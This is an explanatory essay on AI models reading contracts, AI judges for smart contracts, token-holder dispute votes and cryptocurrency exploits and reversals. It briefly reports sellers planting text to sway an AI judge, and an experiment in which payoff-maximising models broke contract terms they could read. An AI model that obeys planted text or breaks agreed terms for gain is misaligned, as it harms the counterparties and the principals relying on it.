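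Agreement among the models was a good sign of accuracy. All six were right on 87 of the 119 contracts and chose the same wrong answer on only two, so when they all agreed, they were right 98% of the time. On the other 30 contracts, the average model was right about 57% of the time. An arbitration service could let the models decide when they all agree and send the remaining quarter of cases to a person. The models would still sometimes agree on a wrong answer about an unusual deal. Every model failed on the same five contracts, each of which reversed a usual rule. One let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without asking the owner.

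Multiple-choice questions may also overstate the models' ability. In a further test with 145 contracts, the researchers asked the models only which side should win. On the disputes that models found hardest, seeing the contract raised accuracy from 26% to 49%, which is no better than chance. When the models had to write the missing clause, another model judged 53% of their attempts correct without the contract and 61% with it. Seeing the contract clearly helped, but less than the headline figure suggests.

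### Whether a model's reading can be trusted

The legal scholar Jonathan Choi objects that models' judgements are "highly sensitive to prompt phrasing, output processing methods, and choice of model". In reply, Arbel and Hoffman calculate from Choi's own data that rewording the question changed GPT-4.1's verdict at most 3% of the time in two of Choi's five disputes and at most 9% in a third. In the other two, the figure was between 28% and 52%. They note that all five disputes came from the most contested kinds of appeal. They also argue that people vary more than models do, but the figures they cite are too close to show this. The typical person in Choi's study was 21 to 23 points from the average human answer, and the three models were about 20 to 24 points from it.

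Even if models vary no more than people, their variation is easier to exploit. A litigant can ask a model the same question a hundred times and keep the most favorable answer, but can't do this with a judge. Arbel and Hoffman would therefore require anyone who submits a model's reading to disclose the model and version, the prompt and the settings. The other side could then run its own query. The judge would treat the results as evidence and still write the decision.

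James Grimmelmann, Benjamin Sobel and David Stein argue more fundamentally that "no experiment can determine whether a generative method yields correct results", because legal meaning has no accessible right answer to check against. The hidden clauses provide such an answer only for terms the parties really settled. If the parties left a point vague because they disagreed about it, a model may still predict a term with great confidence, even though they never agreed on one.

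Arbel and Hoffman accept this limit. They guess that most live disputes involve points the parties agreed on, or would have agreed on if they had thought about them. But they acknowledge that disputes with predictable answers tend to settle, which would leave judges with the harder ones.

Parties can limit manipulation by choosing the judge's model in advance. Arbel and Hoffman propose a "choice of model" clause, which names the model and the procedure for using it, much as contracts already name the law that governs them. Both sides could then run a draft through the model to see how it would fill each gap. AI agents could do this with little effort. For example, the designer's agent could discover before signing that the model interprets "final files" to include the editable version.

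A party that dislikes the prediction may still keep quiet to save the deal, so a later court couldn't treat silence as consent. The model may also change. Arbel and Hoffman think a clause that names a model without a version should cover that model's successors, but a successor might produce a different answer about the same gap. Parties that rely on a test before signing should therefore name the exact version and a substitute in case the provider withdraws it. If they name a panel of models, they also need a rule for ties, since the six models produced no majority on eight of the 119 contracts.

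### Contracts that no person wrote

People wrote the contracts in these experiments. When people bargain, a seller who accepts more risk usually asks for a higher price, so the written clauses are evidence of what the parties would have agreed to in the missing ones. Arbel and Hoffman warn that this may not hold for contracts written by AI agents. A model might predict the missing clause just as well, but it would be predicting what another model would have written, which may not be what either principal wanted.

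They suggest that courts might look to the principals' instructions instead. This would work if the buyer had told its agent to insist on editable files, but not if the buyer had only asked for a good logo. The designer also never saw the buyer's instructions, so it would be unfair to hold the designer to a requirement that the buyer's agent forgot to mention.

Hoffman considers another answer, from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who held that judges construct the reading that best fits everything around the text, like a novelist adding a chapter to a book that others began, rather than recover a meaning from somebody's mind. The absence of a mind would then matter little. Hoffman worries that two agents that meet once, overnight, have no earlier dealings for a judge to build on. This worry seems slightly overstated for ordinary purchases, because a judge could still ask what designers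 normally deliver to their clients. It is more serious for new kinds of deal that only agents make.

Before ChatGPT appeared, Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett proposed self-driving contracts, which would leave a court nothing to interpret. In Hoffman's description, the parties set a broad objective, and software turns it into specific terms when the time comes to perform. In the visa example, the travel agency would have to get the visa in time for the family's trip, instead of within 30 days. If a strike closed the consulate, the software could set a new deadline of 31 days, and the agency would still earn its fee.

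Such a contract needs an objective that software can apply. "In time for the trip" is fairly clear, but "a fair price" for a data feed is not. If the software sets that price after the supplier has paid for its preparations, whoever controls the software can pressure the supplier into accepting a low price. Hoffman adds that Casey and Niblett had deterministic software in mind. A language model might choose 31 days on one run and 35 on the next. The parties could agree to accept the result of the first run, but the loser would have no good way to show that the software had made a mistake.

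### AI judges for smart contracts

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes using a separate AI judge as the oracle when the work is too complicated for a smart contract to assess. The judge would receive the work and the contract's requirements and return a pass or fail verdict. The smart contract would then pay the worker or withhold payment.

This is fast enough for agents and cheap enough for small jobs, but the designer can't receive half the fee for a logo that meets half the brief, because the verdict is pass or fail. To allow partial payment, the parties would have to divide the work into stages or let the judge award part of the fee.

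A seller who would profit from an AI judge's error may also put text in its work to sway the judge. Tomašev and colleagues want safeguards against such manipulation, and independent bodies to supply the judges and strictly test their performance. Independence matters because a platform that supplies both the seller's agent and the judge has a conflict of interest.

How accurate a judge must be depends on how much a cheat could win. In the escrow example, a buyer who posts a bond of 15 gains by challenging good work if the judge wrongly sides with the buyer more than 13% of the time. The models in Arbel and Hoffman's main test were wrong 12% of the time, and 40% of the time on clauses that reversed the usual rule. The comparison is rough, because errors in that test didn't always favour the buyer, and the models were reading contracts rather than inspecting work. But it suggests an escrow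 scheme for unusual deals would need larger bonds or a better judge.

### Putting the question to a vote

Some smart contracts rely on a vote to settle disputed facts. On Polymarket, people bet on events, and a program pays the winners once it receives the result. Anyone who doubts a proposed result can challenge it. The dispute then goes to UMA, a separate platform whose token holders debate the question online and vote, and holders with more tokens get more votes.

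In June 2026, the United States and Iran announced an agreement, and bettors on Polymarket disputed whether it was the "permanent peace deal" they had bet on. Polymarket's rules required an agreement to state explicitly that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, and excluded temporary deals, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s $354M Iran Dispute Exposes Prediction Markets’ Settlement Problem*. One side quoted Pakistan's prime minister, who had called the agreement an immediate and permanent end to military operations. The other side pointed out that the agreement reopened the Strait of Hormuz for only 60 days and that nobody had signed a final document.

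Bloomberg Tax's *Polymarket Traders Clash Over $345 Million Iran Peace Market* (2026) reports that trading on whether and when the countries would sign a deal exceeded $345 million. The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* (2026) reports that one market with a June 15 deadline accounted for over $120 million, and that 99% of the voting power had backed "yes" by June 17.

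"Yes" won. NEWSru.co.il's *Меморандум о прекращении огня между США и Ираном вызвал конфликт на платформе* (2026) puts the final total at nearly $480 million and reports the losers' objections. They said that the memorandum committed the two countries to negotiate a final agreement within 60 days, which suggested that this one was temporary, and that it was officially signed on June 17, two days after the deadline. They also complained that Polymarket had ignored their appeals, and they planned to go to court.

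The wording was debatable, and a judge might have reached the same result, but the process is harder to defend. Nine token holders control half the voting power (Dina, 2026, *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*). Voters don't have to reveal who they are or what they have bet, and traders could keep betting on the outcome during the dispute (杨, *Polymarket伊朗和平合约陷争议*). A court would normally remove a judge who had money on the case, but NEWSru.co.il reports that at least three cryptocurrency wallets that had bet on "yes" also voted for it.

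One of the losers calculated that the seven largest holders cast more than half the votes in a dispute with 565 participants. If close to 99% of the final vote was for "yes", it would almost certainly have won without those seven. But smaller holders may have followed the large ones, so the near-unanimous result doesn't mean that hundreds of people independently read the rules the same way.

An earlier dispute was over whether Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky would wear a suit between May 22 and June 30, 2025. On June 24 he attended a NATO summit in what many news outlets called a suit. UMA at first accepted that it was a suit, then reversed the decision after token holders challenged it, according to CryptoSlate's *Polymarket faces backlash over disputed $200M Zelensky ‘suit’ market*.

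UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, told DL News that he had seen no evidence of collusion. He argued that token holders have a strong reason to vote honestly, because a manipulated system would make their tokens worthless. That reason holds only while a holder could lose more on the tokens than they could win on the bet. Someone with $1 million in tokens and $3 million to win on a bet would profit from a false vote even if the tokens became worthless. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* reports that trading in the suit market reached $242 million when all UMA tokens together were worth $95 million. The trading total overstates what was at stake, since the same bet can change hands many times, but the potential winnings were still large compared with many voters' holdings.

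Nobody would sacrifice $1 million in tokens to win a dispute over a $200 logo, but voters also have little reason to read the brief in a case that small.

### How to find out which judge is best

The evidence so far doesn't allow a ranking. The lawyers in Arbel and Hoffman's experiment answered survey questions without hearing witnesses or arguments from either side, so their 59% may understate what a judge can do in a real case. Nobody can calculate an error rate for UMA from the Iran and suit disputes, because people still disagree about the right answers.

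A fair test would give the same disputes to arbitrators, AI judges and token holders. Researchers could use hidden clauses to test how well each reads a contract, as long as many of them reversed the usual rule. They could test judgements of fact by planting known faults in the work, such as false figures in a data feed. They should also let the parties argue their cases and try to mislead the judge, and give some token holders a stake in the result.

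The best judge would still depend on the price of the deal. Suppose an AI judge errs 12% of the time and charges almost nothing, while an arbitrator errs 5% of the time and charges $300. If a wrong ruling costs the full price of the deal, the AI judge would cost an average of $24 on a $200 logo, and the arbitrator would cost $310, including the fee. On a $20,000 order, the AI judge would cost $2,400 and the arbitrator $1,300. The arbitrator would be the better choice for deals above about $4,300.

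Contracts written by agents need a different test, because a hidden clause shows only what the agents wrote, which may not be what their principals wanted. Before the agents negotiate, researchers could ask both principals what they would want to happen if certain problems arose. After the agents signed a contract, each judge would rule on those problems without seeing the principals' answers. Where both principals had given the same answer, the researchers could count how often each judge's ruling matched it.

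## When the code runs as written but not as meant

A smart contract can run exactly as written and still cost people a great deal of money. The code may contain a mistake, the program may act on bad information, or something may happen that nobody planned for. Supporters hope the parties will rarely need a judge, because the program gives neither side a chance to break the agreement, but these losses can occur without either side breaking it.

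An exploit uses a smart contract to take assets in a way the contract's makers did not intend. People who profit from exploits often argue that they only did what the code allowed. Two American criminal prosecutions have tested this defence, and judges acquitted the defendants of wire fraud in both.

### A repayment that nobody made

In October 2026, an attacker took about $1.0 million from TranchePool, a lending pool on the Avalanche blockchain. The pool lent USDC, a digital token worth one dollar, up to a limit. Repaying a loan was meant to free the same amount for new borrowing. According to the security firm SlowMist, the program treated a scheduled repayment as received although nobody had paid it. This restored about $1.013 million of credit, and the attacker drew that amount a second time.

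Suppose a pool lends a borrower 100, the borrower's full limit, and on the due date the program records a repayment without receiving the money. The program then lends the borrower another 100, which would have been safe if the first loan had been repaid. The borrower now owes the lenders 200, twice the limit.

Blockaid, another security firm, explained the loss differently. EconoTimes' *Avalanche Tranche Vault Loses About $1.01 Million in USD Coin (USDC)* (2026) reports Blockaid's view that the attacker inflated a balance of shares in the pool and exchanged the shares for the remaining money. The firms agree on the amount lost, and both place the mistake in the pool's own bookkeeping.

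A prose contract could contain the same mistake. It might state that the limit goes back up "on each repayment date" and omit "if the borrower has paid". A court would probably read the missing condition into the contract, but a program can't supply it.

Small sales can go wrong in the same way. SlowMist reports that Slice, an online commerce program, lost about $41,000 that month because it counted money as received without checking that it had arrived. Older coding mistakes at The DAO, Parity and Compound cost far more.

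Victims often have little chance of getting the money back. The company that issues a digital dollar can sometimes freeze stolen tokens. Blockaid reviewed 60 major exploits and found that a freeze was technically possible in 16, but no issuer had frozen the tokens in any of them. Within 18 minutes, thieves had typically moved the stolen digital dollars to an exchange with no central operator, where they often swapped them for assets that nobody could freeze.

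Coding mistakes are the easiest of the three kinds of failure to prevent. The lenders could have simulated a borrower who misses a payment, much as Holden and Malani suggest testing a program before signing. A machine-checked proof would also have helped, but only if someone had first written down the correct rule.

### Prices the program could not question

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange run by smart contracts. Its users could borrow against assets they held there, and a program set each user's limit from market prices. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to push up the price of Mango's own token. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes how he then borrowed about $110 million of other users' money against the inflated value. He returned about $67 million after Mango's token holders voted to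 let him keep the rest.

The program calculated correctly and used a real market price, but a real price can be manipulated. A painter who secretly buys their own picture for $1 million also creates a real sale price, and a bank that relied on that price when accepting the picture as security for a loan would probably lose money.

Prices can also be false. In July 2026 an attacker took $23.75 million from Ostium, a trading platform, after compromising the outside systems that supplied its prices. SC Media's *Ostium trading platform loses $23.75 million in off-chain exploit* (2026) reports that the theft did not directly affect traders' deposits, because Ostium kept those deposits in separate contracts. Ostium paused trading afterwards.

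A second, independent source of prices might have exposed the false reports at Ostium. It would have helped Mango less, because Eisenberg's trades affected the token's price on other exchanges too. A better safeguard for Mango would have been a low limit on how much anyone could borrow against a thinly traded token.

An insurance contract that pays after a heatwave has the same weakness if the farmer can warm the thermometer.

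### An auction with hardly any bidders

MakerDAO was a lending system on Ethereum. Users deposited ether and borrowed Dai, a token meant to be worth one dollar. They had to keep at least $150 of ether as collateral for every 100 Dai they borrowed. If the value fell below that, a program auctioned the ether to cover the loan and a 13% penalty, then returned any leftover ether to the borrower.

On March 12, 2020, as markets panicked over COVID-19, ether lost more than 40% of its value. Thousands of loans needed an auction at about the same time, and Ethereum became so congested that many of the usual automated bidders could not get their bids through. Some bidders faced no competition and won with bids of zero, taking ether worth about $8 million in total.

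Suppose a borrower owes 100 and the value of the ether securing the loan has fallen to 140. The table compares a competitive auction with one won by a bid of zero.

| | Competitive auction | Winning bid of zero |
|---|---|---|
| Winning bidder | pays 113 for ether worth about 113 | pays nothing for ether worth 140 |
| Borrower | gets back ether worth about 27 | gets nothing back |
| MakerDAO | recovers the 100 and a penalty of 13 | loses the 100 |

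The auctions left MakerDAO more than $5 million short. It covered the gap by creating and selling new tokens, which diluted existing holders' stakes. It also lengthened the bidding period from 10 minutes to six hours. Borrowers asked for compensation, but the token holders voted against it.

MakerDAO's auction was what economists call an incomplete contract, because it had no rule for a day when most bidders could not reach it. The prices were accurate, and the rule that the highest bid wins is sensible when several people are bidding. A human auctioneer would have stopped the sale. A minimum price would have ruled out the zero bids, but MakerDAO would then have needed another rule for ether that nobody bought while its price kept falling.

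Tornado Cash is a service that hides who sent a cryptocurrency payment. According to White in *Assume it's cooked*, researchers at the Ethereum Foundation warned that part of the mathematics protecting its deposits was no longer safe. Nobody can repair the service's contracts because they cannot be changed. The service held about $491 million when the foundation told users to withdraw their money over the following weeks.

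*The Agent Economy* describes an example deal in which a program pays after checking a cryptographic proof. The deal works only as long as nobody can forge such a proof.

### The Eisenberg case

Prosecutors charged Eisenberg with commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud (fraud using electronic communications). He said his trading strategy was legal. In 2024 a jury convicted him on all three counts. The U.S. Department of Justice called it its first case of open-market cryptocurrency manipulation.

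In May 2025 the trial judge, Arun Subramanian, overturned the verdict. He vacated the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong district. Prosecutors then had to decide whether to retry the defendant on them (Bloomberg Law, *Crypto Trader's Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case*, 2025). Subramanian acquitted the defendant on the wire fraud charge.

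Wire fraud requires a false statement or promise, and Subramanian found no evidence of one. Mango had no terms of service, and nothing at trial showed that users had to promise to repay. They pressed a button marked "borrow", which in his view could just as well have read "access collateral". Eisenberg had not lied about the value of his collateral either, because the platform measured it automatically.

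Prosecutors appealed, and in a brief filed on December 22, 2025, the latest step that DL News reports, they argue that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also cite the instructions in Mango's user guide for borrowers to pay interest and keep enough collateral until they had repaid the loan. They add that fraud doesn't depend on a written contract, and that Mango's program was no different in principle from the software a bank uses to approve loans. People controlled the program and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

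The prosecutors are probably right that "borrow" implies repayment. A friend who borrows $20 is expected to pay it back, even without written terms. But the word has a weaker meaning in lending systems of this kind, which are usually designed to handle some borrowers never repaying. If a user deposits 150, borrows 100 and disappears, the program sells the deposit and the lenders get their money back.

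Eisenberg's failure to repay hurt Mango's users only because his collateral was worth much less than its price. What he did is therefore better described as market manipulation than as a broken promise to repay, and the judge did not reject the manipulation charge on its merits.

WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) reads the decision similarly. The law firm accepts that a platform's code can help determine what its users may expect of each other, and so whether one of them has cheated. But the judge did not find Mango's code relevant to trades that affected prices on other platforms, and he assessed those trades by their effect on the wider market.

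### The brothers and the trading bots

In the second prosecution, prosecutors said that the brothers Anton and James Peraire-Bueno lured other people's trading bots into a trap in April 2023 and took $25 million in 12 seconds. The brothers used a flaw in MEV-Boost, software that most of Ethereum's validators rely on. Validators check new transactions before the blockchain records them.

Prosecutors charged the brothers with wire fraud and with conspiring to commit wire fraud and money laundering. The defence called their conduct a legitimate trading strategy. The jury deadlocked in November 2025. Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on November 16, 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case*.

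Clarke ruled that prosecutors had failed to prove a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement capable of influencing the decision it was aimed at. The brothers had submitted some false data to a relay, a service that passes transactions to validators. Although a person might have felt deceived by the false data, it had no effect on what the relay did, as Chowdhary (2026) explains in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*.

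Clarke also noted that the trades "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct". She expressly left open whether the brothers had acted morally and whether they had committed crimes that prosecutors hadn't charged.

This acquittal is probably final, because American prosecutors generally can't appeal when a judge acquits after a jury has deadlocked. They generally can when a judge overturns a guilty verdict, as in Eisenberg's case, because an appeal court can restore the verdict without a second trial.

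### Whether an exploit is a breach

Neither case decided whether anyone had broken a contract. Fraud requires deception, but a breach doesn't.

If the code is the whole agreement, nothing the code permits can be a breach, so the claim that code removes breach is true by definition. That does not help lenders who have lost $1 million. If the agreement also includes a signed document, terms of service or a user guide, a payment can follow the code and still break the contract.

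The TranchePool loss may or may not have involved a breach of contract. If the person who drew the money had signed a loan agreement with a limit, the second draw broke it. If the person was a stranger, there was no agreement to break, but the lenders could still try to recover the money as a mistaken payment, as Copytrack did.

The Peraire-Buenos had no contract with the bots' owners either. Both sides used the same network, but neither had promised the other anything.

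Contract law also has tests that don't require a lie, such as the UNCITRAL Model Law's optional rule on unexpected actions. Anyone who draws the same credit twice should know that the lenders didn't expect to pay twice. Eisenberg would also have struggled under this rule, since no lender expects to value collateral at a price the borrower has created.

MakerDAO's zero bidders have a better case. They didn't cause the crash or the congestion, and the rules allowed any bid. They resemble B2C2, which won in *Quoine* despite an absurd price. A price of zero would clearly fail the test that Mance proposed in dissent, which is based on what a reasonable trader would have thought. But MakerDAO wrote the auction rules and could have set a minimum bid, so it seems fairer for MakerDAO to bear the loss than for bidders who followed the rules. The borrowers didn't write the rules, so their claim against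 MakerDAO is stronger than MakerDAO's claim against the bidders.

A platform can avoid much of this argument by adding two sentences to its terms. Mango could have stated that borrowers must repay their loans and must not trade to distort the price of their collateral. Eisenberg's trades would then have clearly breached the terms. But such terms help only if the platform can find the user, and many smart contracts accept anyone with a wallet.

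### What the loss figures count

Faulty contract code accounts for a fairly small share of stolen cryptocurrency. *11 Crypto Wallet Breaches Cost $208 Million in November* (Rivas, 2026) reports that the security firm CertiK counted 63 incidents in November 2026, with losses of $268.2 million. Of this, $207.6 million came from wallet breaches, in which an attacker gains control of the account that holds the money. Exploits, the category closest to faulty code, had the most incidents but cost only $21.5 million.

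One theft from the French bank Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, which CertiK put at $133 million, made up almost half the total. It must be among the wallet breaches, since all the other categories together total only $60.6 million. But the attackers took the money from the bank's own account, so "wallet breach" is a loose description. The table shows how much this theft affects each category's share of the total.

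| CertiK's category | Incidents | Losses | Share of total | Share without the bank theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallet breaches | 11 | $207.6 million | 77% | 55% |
| Exploits | 34 | $21.5 million | 8% | 16% |
| Stolen private keys | 6 | $22.1 million | 8% | 16% |
| Everything else | 12 | $17.0 million | 6% | 13% |

PeckShield, another security firm, put October's losses at $6.48 billion. CoinLab's *PeckShield* (2026) reports that almost all of it came from one theft, at the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on October 29. BNN Bloomberg's *Gone in 20 minutes* (2026) gives the amount stolen as $6.3 billion, a record. The blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs traced $6.36 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Probes Wider Breach After Estimated $6.3 Billion Theft* (2026). October's other losses came to between about $120 million and $180 million, depending on which estimate of the theft is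 right.

The money came from hot wallets, accounts that an exchange keeps connected to the internet for daily use. *The $6.3 billion Binance hack* (Roberts, 2026) reports that Binance at first said a compromised developer laptop was the likely cause. Two days after the theft, Binance had not established how the breach happened. Nothing reported so far points to a badly written smart contract.

Totals like these also overstate what thieves can keep. White (2026) explains in *Attacker gets away with up to $3 billion from Binance* that one early estimate of $5.9 billion included tokens their issuers had already frozen and valued rarely traded tokens at prices the thief could never get. Issuers froze about $2.4 billion within hours, in sharp contrast to the 60 exploits that Blockaid reviewed before the theft. Issuers may respond faster to the world's largest exchange than to a pool that has lost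 $1 million.

None of this shows that smart contracts are safe, because the figures don't compare losses with the amount of money that programs handled correctly. They also count thefts rather than failed deals, so they leave out cases such as a designer who goes unpaid because the buyer never pressed a button.

Wallet breaches also matter to people who rely on code, because a program accepts any valid signature, even one made with a stolen key. In October, thieves took about $398,000 from 29 users of Predict.fun, a betting market. SlowMist reports that the thieves signed every transfer with the owner's stolen key and didn't exploit any of the market's own contracts.

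### Cases between people, deals between agents

None of these cases is known to have involved an AI agent built on a language model. The nearest parallels involve simpler trading bots. On October 26, 2026, a bot took about $7.45 million from a badly configured account on Avalanche before an attacker who was trying to do the same could take it. SlowMist reports a claim that the bot acted to protect the money, and says negotiations are under way to return it for a reward of 5% to 10%, or roughly $370,000 to $745,000. The owner has very little leverage because the other party already has the money.

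A coding mistake does the same damage whether a person or an agent finds it. Most purchases by agents will be too small to attract thieves individually, but agents may all use the same program. If a program takes 1,000 logo orders a day and holds each $200 payment for a week, it holds about $1.4 million at any time, which is more than TranchePool lost. Separate contracts would limit some failures, as they did at Ostium, but contracts copied from one program all contain the same mistakes.

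MakerDAO's auctions depended on competing bots, and many of the bots failed at the same time for the same reason. AI agents could also fail together. If most buyers' agents ran on one company's model, an outage at that company could leave a seller with a single bidder.

Agents may be quicker than people to take whatever the code allows. In ContractSim, models whose operators told them to maximise their payoff often broke terms they could read. The buyers in Yao's experiment used every advantage the contract gave them. Neither experiment included a coding mistake to exploit, so the evidence is indirect. A careful principal would tell its agent to report an obvious error instead of profiting from it.

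Fraud law may fit AI agents better than it fit the bots in the Peraire-Bueno case. A fixed program ignores false data that its code doesn't use, but an agent built on a language model may buy goods because of the seller's description, so a lie in that description is much more likely to be material.

A fraud charge fits less well when the agent takes the money. Suppose an agent instructed to earn the best return finds a double credit like TranchePool's and draws the money while its principal is asleep. The principal has lied to nobody, and prosecutors would struggle to prove that the principal intended a fraud. The lenders' better claim is that their program paid by mistake, because that claim doesn't depend on the principal's intent. Once the principal wakes up and reads the log, keeping the money is a separate decision, made with knowledge of what happened.

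## Who may change or undo an agreement after it is made

If the principal keeps the money, the lenders will want the payment reversed. A card network can often do that for a shopper, but a smart contract payment can be reversed only if somebody can change the program or the ledger it runs on.

A contract that nobody can alter stops a buyer from reopening the price after the supplier has invested, but it also leaves no way to correct a mistake. Giving someone the power to alter it allows corrections, but the parties then have to trust whoever holds that power.

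### Who holds the key

An upgrade key is a credential that lets its holder replace a program's rules after people have put money into it. It gives the holder residual control, which is the right to decide what the contract leaves open, and often the power to change terms already agreed. With only residual control, the printer in Grossman and Hart's example could refuse a second print run but couldn't change the price of the first.

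Suppose A has put 85 into a program to pay for B's data feed, and B has already spent 60 on preparation. The risks depend on who can change the program.

| Who can change the program | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| A alone | A cuts the price to 50 |
| B alone | B takes the 85 and delivers nothing |
| A and B together | One of them loses its key, and a change both need becomes impossible |
| Any two of A, B and an arbitrator | The arbitrator helps one side cheat the other |
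| The company that runs the program | The company favours its bigger customer, or a thief steals its key |
| Nobody | A mistake stays in the program |

Joint control suits this deal. B can refuse a lower price, and the two parties can still cancel if delivery becomes ruinous. But it doesn't work for a lending program with thousands of users, who can't all sign every repair. The makers of such programs usually give the power to change them to a company, a small council or a vote of token holders.

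If enough of the people who run a blockchain agree to change its ledger, they can undo what a program on it did, even if the program has no upgrade key.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran on Ethereum without managers. Its investors were to vote on what to fund, and a program would pay out the money. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, roughly a seventh of all ether in existence. On June 17, an attacker used a mistake in the code to take about 3.6 million ether, then worth around $60 million.

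The fund's terms stated that its code took priority over any description of the code. In an anonymous letter, someone purporting to be the attacker cited this term to claim the ether as a legitimate reward. The strictest reading of the terms gives that claim some support.

Under the program's rules, nobody could spend the withdrawn ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue. In an informal poll that weighted votes by the amount of ether each voter held, about 87% of the vote favoured reversing the loss, although the voters held only around 5% of all ether. Developers then wrote new software that moved the fund's ether to a program from which investors could withdraw it. On July 20, most of the people and companies that ran Ethereum switched to this software. Engineers call such a change in a blockchain's rules a hard fork.

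Some people refused to switch, arguing that a ledger offers no more certainty than a bank if its users can rewrite it to rescue one fund. They kept running the old version, now called Ethereum Classic, on which the attacker still had the money. Anyone who had owned ether before the split now owned coins on both ledgers.

Nobody could force the minority to accept the new ledger, which is unusual protection for a losing side. This protection would be of little use to the parties to an ordinary contract, because if A and B disagree about a refund and each follows the ledger it prefers, they have two incompatible records of who was paid.

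### Parity and Tornado Cash

Parity Technologies supplied wallets that required several people to approve a payment, and many of these wallets relied on one shared piece of code. On November 6, 2017, a user gained control of that code and deleted it, apparently by accident. The owners of 587 wallets could no longer move their roughly 514,000 ether, then worth around $150 million.

No one had stolen the ether, and there was little doubt about who owned it. But Parity had no key that could restore the code, so releasing the ether would have required another change to Ethereum. A Parity developer proposed one in April 2018. In a poll that weighted votes by how much ether each voter held, about 55% opposed the change and 39% supported it, and the ether is still stuck.

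The people who ran Ethereum therefore had the same power as in 2016 and chose not to use it. The frozen sum was larger in dollars than the theft from The DAO but was only about half a percent of all ether. The owners of the frozen wallets had at least as good a claim as The DAO's investors, but they had fewer supporters. Many who supported the 2016 fork were rescuing their own investment, whereas by 2018 most ether holders had nothing in the frozen wallets and worried about splitting the ledger again.

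A buyer who loses $200 on a logo has no chance of getting this kind of help.

In 2020, Tornado Cash's developers went further than Parity by deliberately giving up the power to change the privacy service's main contracts. Its users have good reason not to want anyone to hold that power. Giving it up also put the contracts beyond the reach of some laws. In November 2024, an American appeals court ruled that the Treasury could not sanction the unchangeable contracts as property, because nobody could own or control them.

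On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned users about the service's cryptography. Because the service could not be repaired, the foundation told them to withdraw but "do not panic and do not rush", as White reports. Two other privacy services that rely on the same cryptography, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $96 million between them. The foundation said that ordinary wallets and Ethereum itself are safe, as Abrams (2026) reports in *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak*.

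Tornado Cash's users are better off than Parity's because they can still withdraw their money. But each user has to do this themselves, because no operator can move the money to safety for them. Anyone who misses the warning or has lost the record needed to withdraw will leave their money at risk. An AI agent could watch for such warnings and withdraw the money for its principal, if the principal trusted it with access.

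### Compound's week of waiting

Holders of the COMP token could repair Compound, a lending program on Ethereum, by voting to change it. Each change had to go through a process of about seven days, including a two-day wait after the vote. This gave users time to withdraw if they disliked the change.

On September 29, 2021, a change that Compound's token holders had approved took effect. It was meant to adjust how Compound distributed new tokens to its users, but an error let some users claim far too many. About $80 million in tokens was at risk. Robert Leshner, the founder of the company that had created Compound, said publicly that nobody had a control to stop the payments. A fix had to go through the same seven-day process as any other change.

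Everyone could therefore see the error while the program kept paying out tokens. On October 3, before the repair took effect, somebody triggered a routine transfer that sent tokens worth more than $60 million into the faulty part of the program. Leshner asked recipients to keep 10% as a reward and return the rest, and threatened to report those who didn't to the tax authorities. Some recipients returned tokens.

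The users' deposits were never in danger, and the delay may have protected them from worse changes at other times. The mistake was to apply the same delay to every change. A change that lets somebody take money out needs a long delay because users may need time to leave before it takes effect. Stopping an accidental giveaway is unlikely to hurt anyone except the people receiving it, so it doesn't need the same delay.

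The DAO had used its waiting period more effectively, since its program delayed payments while Compound's delayed repairs.

### Freezes on Sui and Arbitrum

Validators on newer blockchains have intervened much faster. On May 22, 2025, an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on the Sui blockchain. Sui's validators froze $162 million of it by refusing to process transfers from the attacker's accounts, but the rest had already left Sui.

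Sui's validators could block the $162 million stolen in the Cetus hack, but they needed a change in Sui's rules to return it. According to Sui, anyone who held its token could take part in the vote on that change by assigning tokens to a validator that shared their view. The change needed a majority by June 3. The vote ended on May 29 with validators representing more than 90% of the assigned tokens in favour, as Jakobson reports in *Sui Validators Vote to Restore $162 Million to Hacked Cetus Users*. The money went to a wallet that Cetus, the Sui Foundation and a security auditor jointly controlled, according to CryptoSlate's *Sui community approves release of $162M in tokens frozen during Cetus hack*.

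The vote decided only what to do with money that the validators had already frozen. If the vote had failed, the attacker would still have needed the validators' cooperation to spend any of it.

A council at Arbitrum, a service that processes transactions for Ethereum, made a comparable freeze in 2026. In April, an attacker took $292 million from a project called Kelp DAO. On April 20, the council moved 30,766 ether out of an account linked to the attacker, without the account holder's signature. The ether was worth about $71.1 million, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit* (2026). Releasing it required a further decision by Arbitrum's token holders.

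Most people who replied to the Arbitrum council's notice, *Security Council Emergency Action* (2026), welcomed the rescue, but several worried about the precedent. Robby Greenfield pointed out that nine of the council's 12 members could change the network's basic rules immediately, and that nothing limited this power to recovering stolen money. Others asked the council to publish the conditions under which it would act. One thought the community was lucky that the council had honest intentions.

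The council intervened again on October 30, a day after the theft from Binance. Basis Desk's *Arbitrum Council Freezes Binance Exploit Funds* (2026), an AI-generated news story, reports that the council moved 8,425 ether and about 74.6 million of Arbitrum's own tokens. At the prices listed in the story, these were worth just over $30 million, which matches the figure in Brooks's *Arbitrum’s $30M Recovery Exposes Centralization Risks* (2026).

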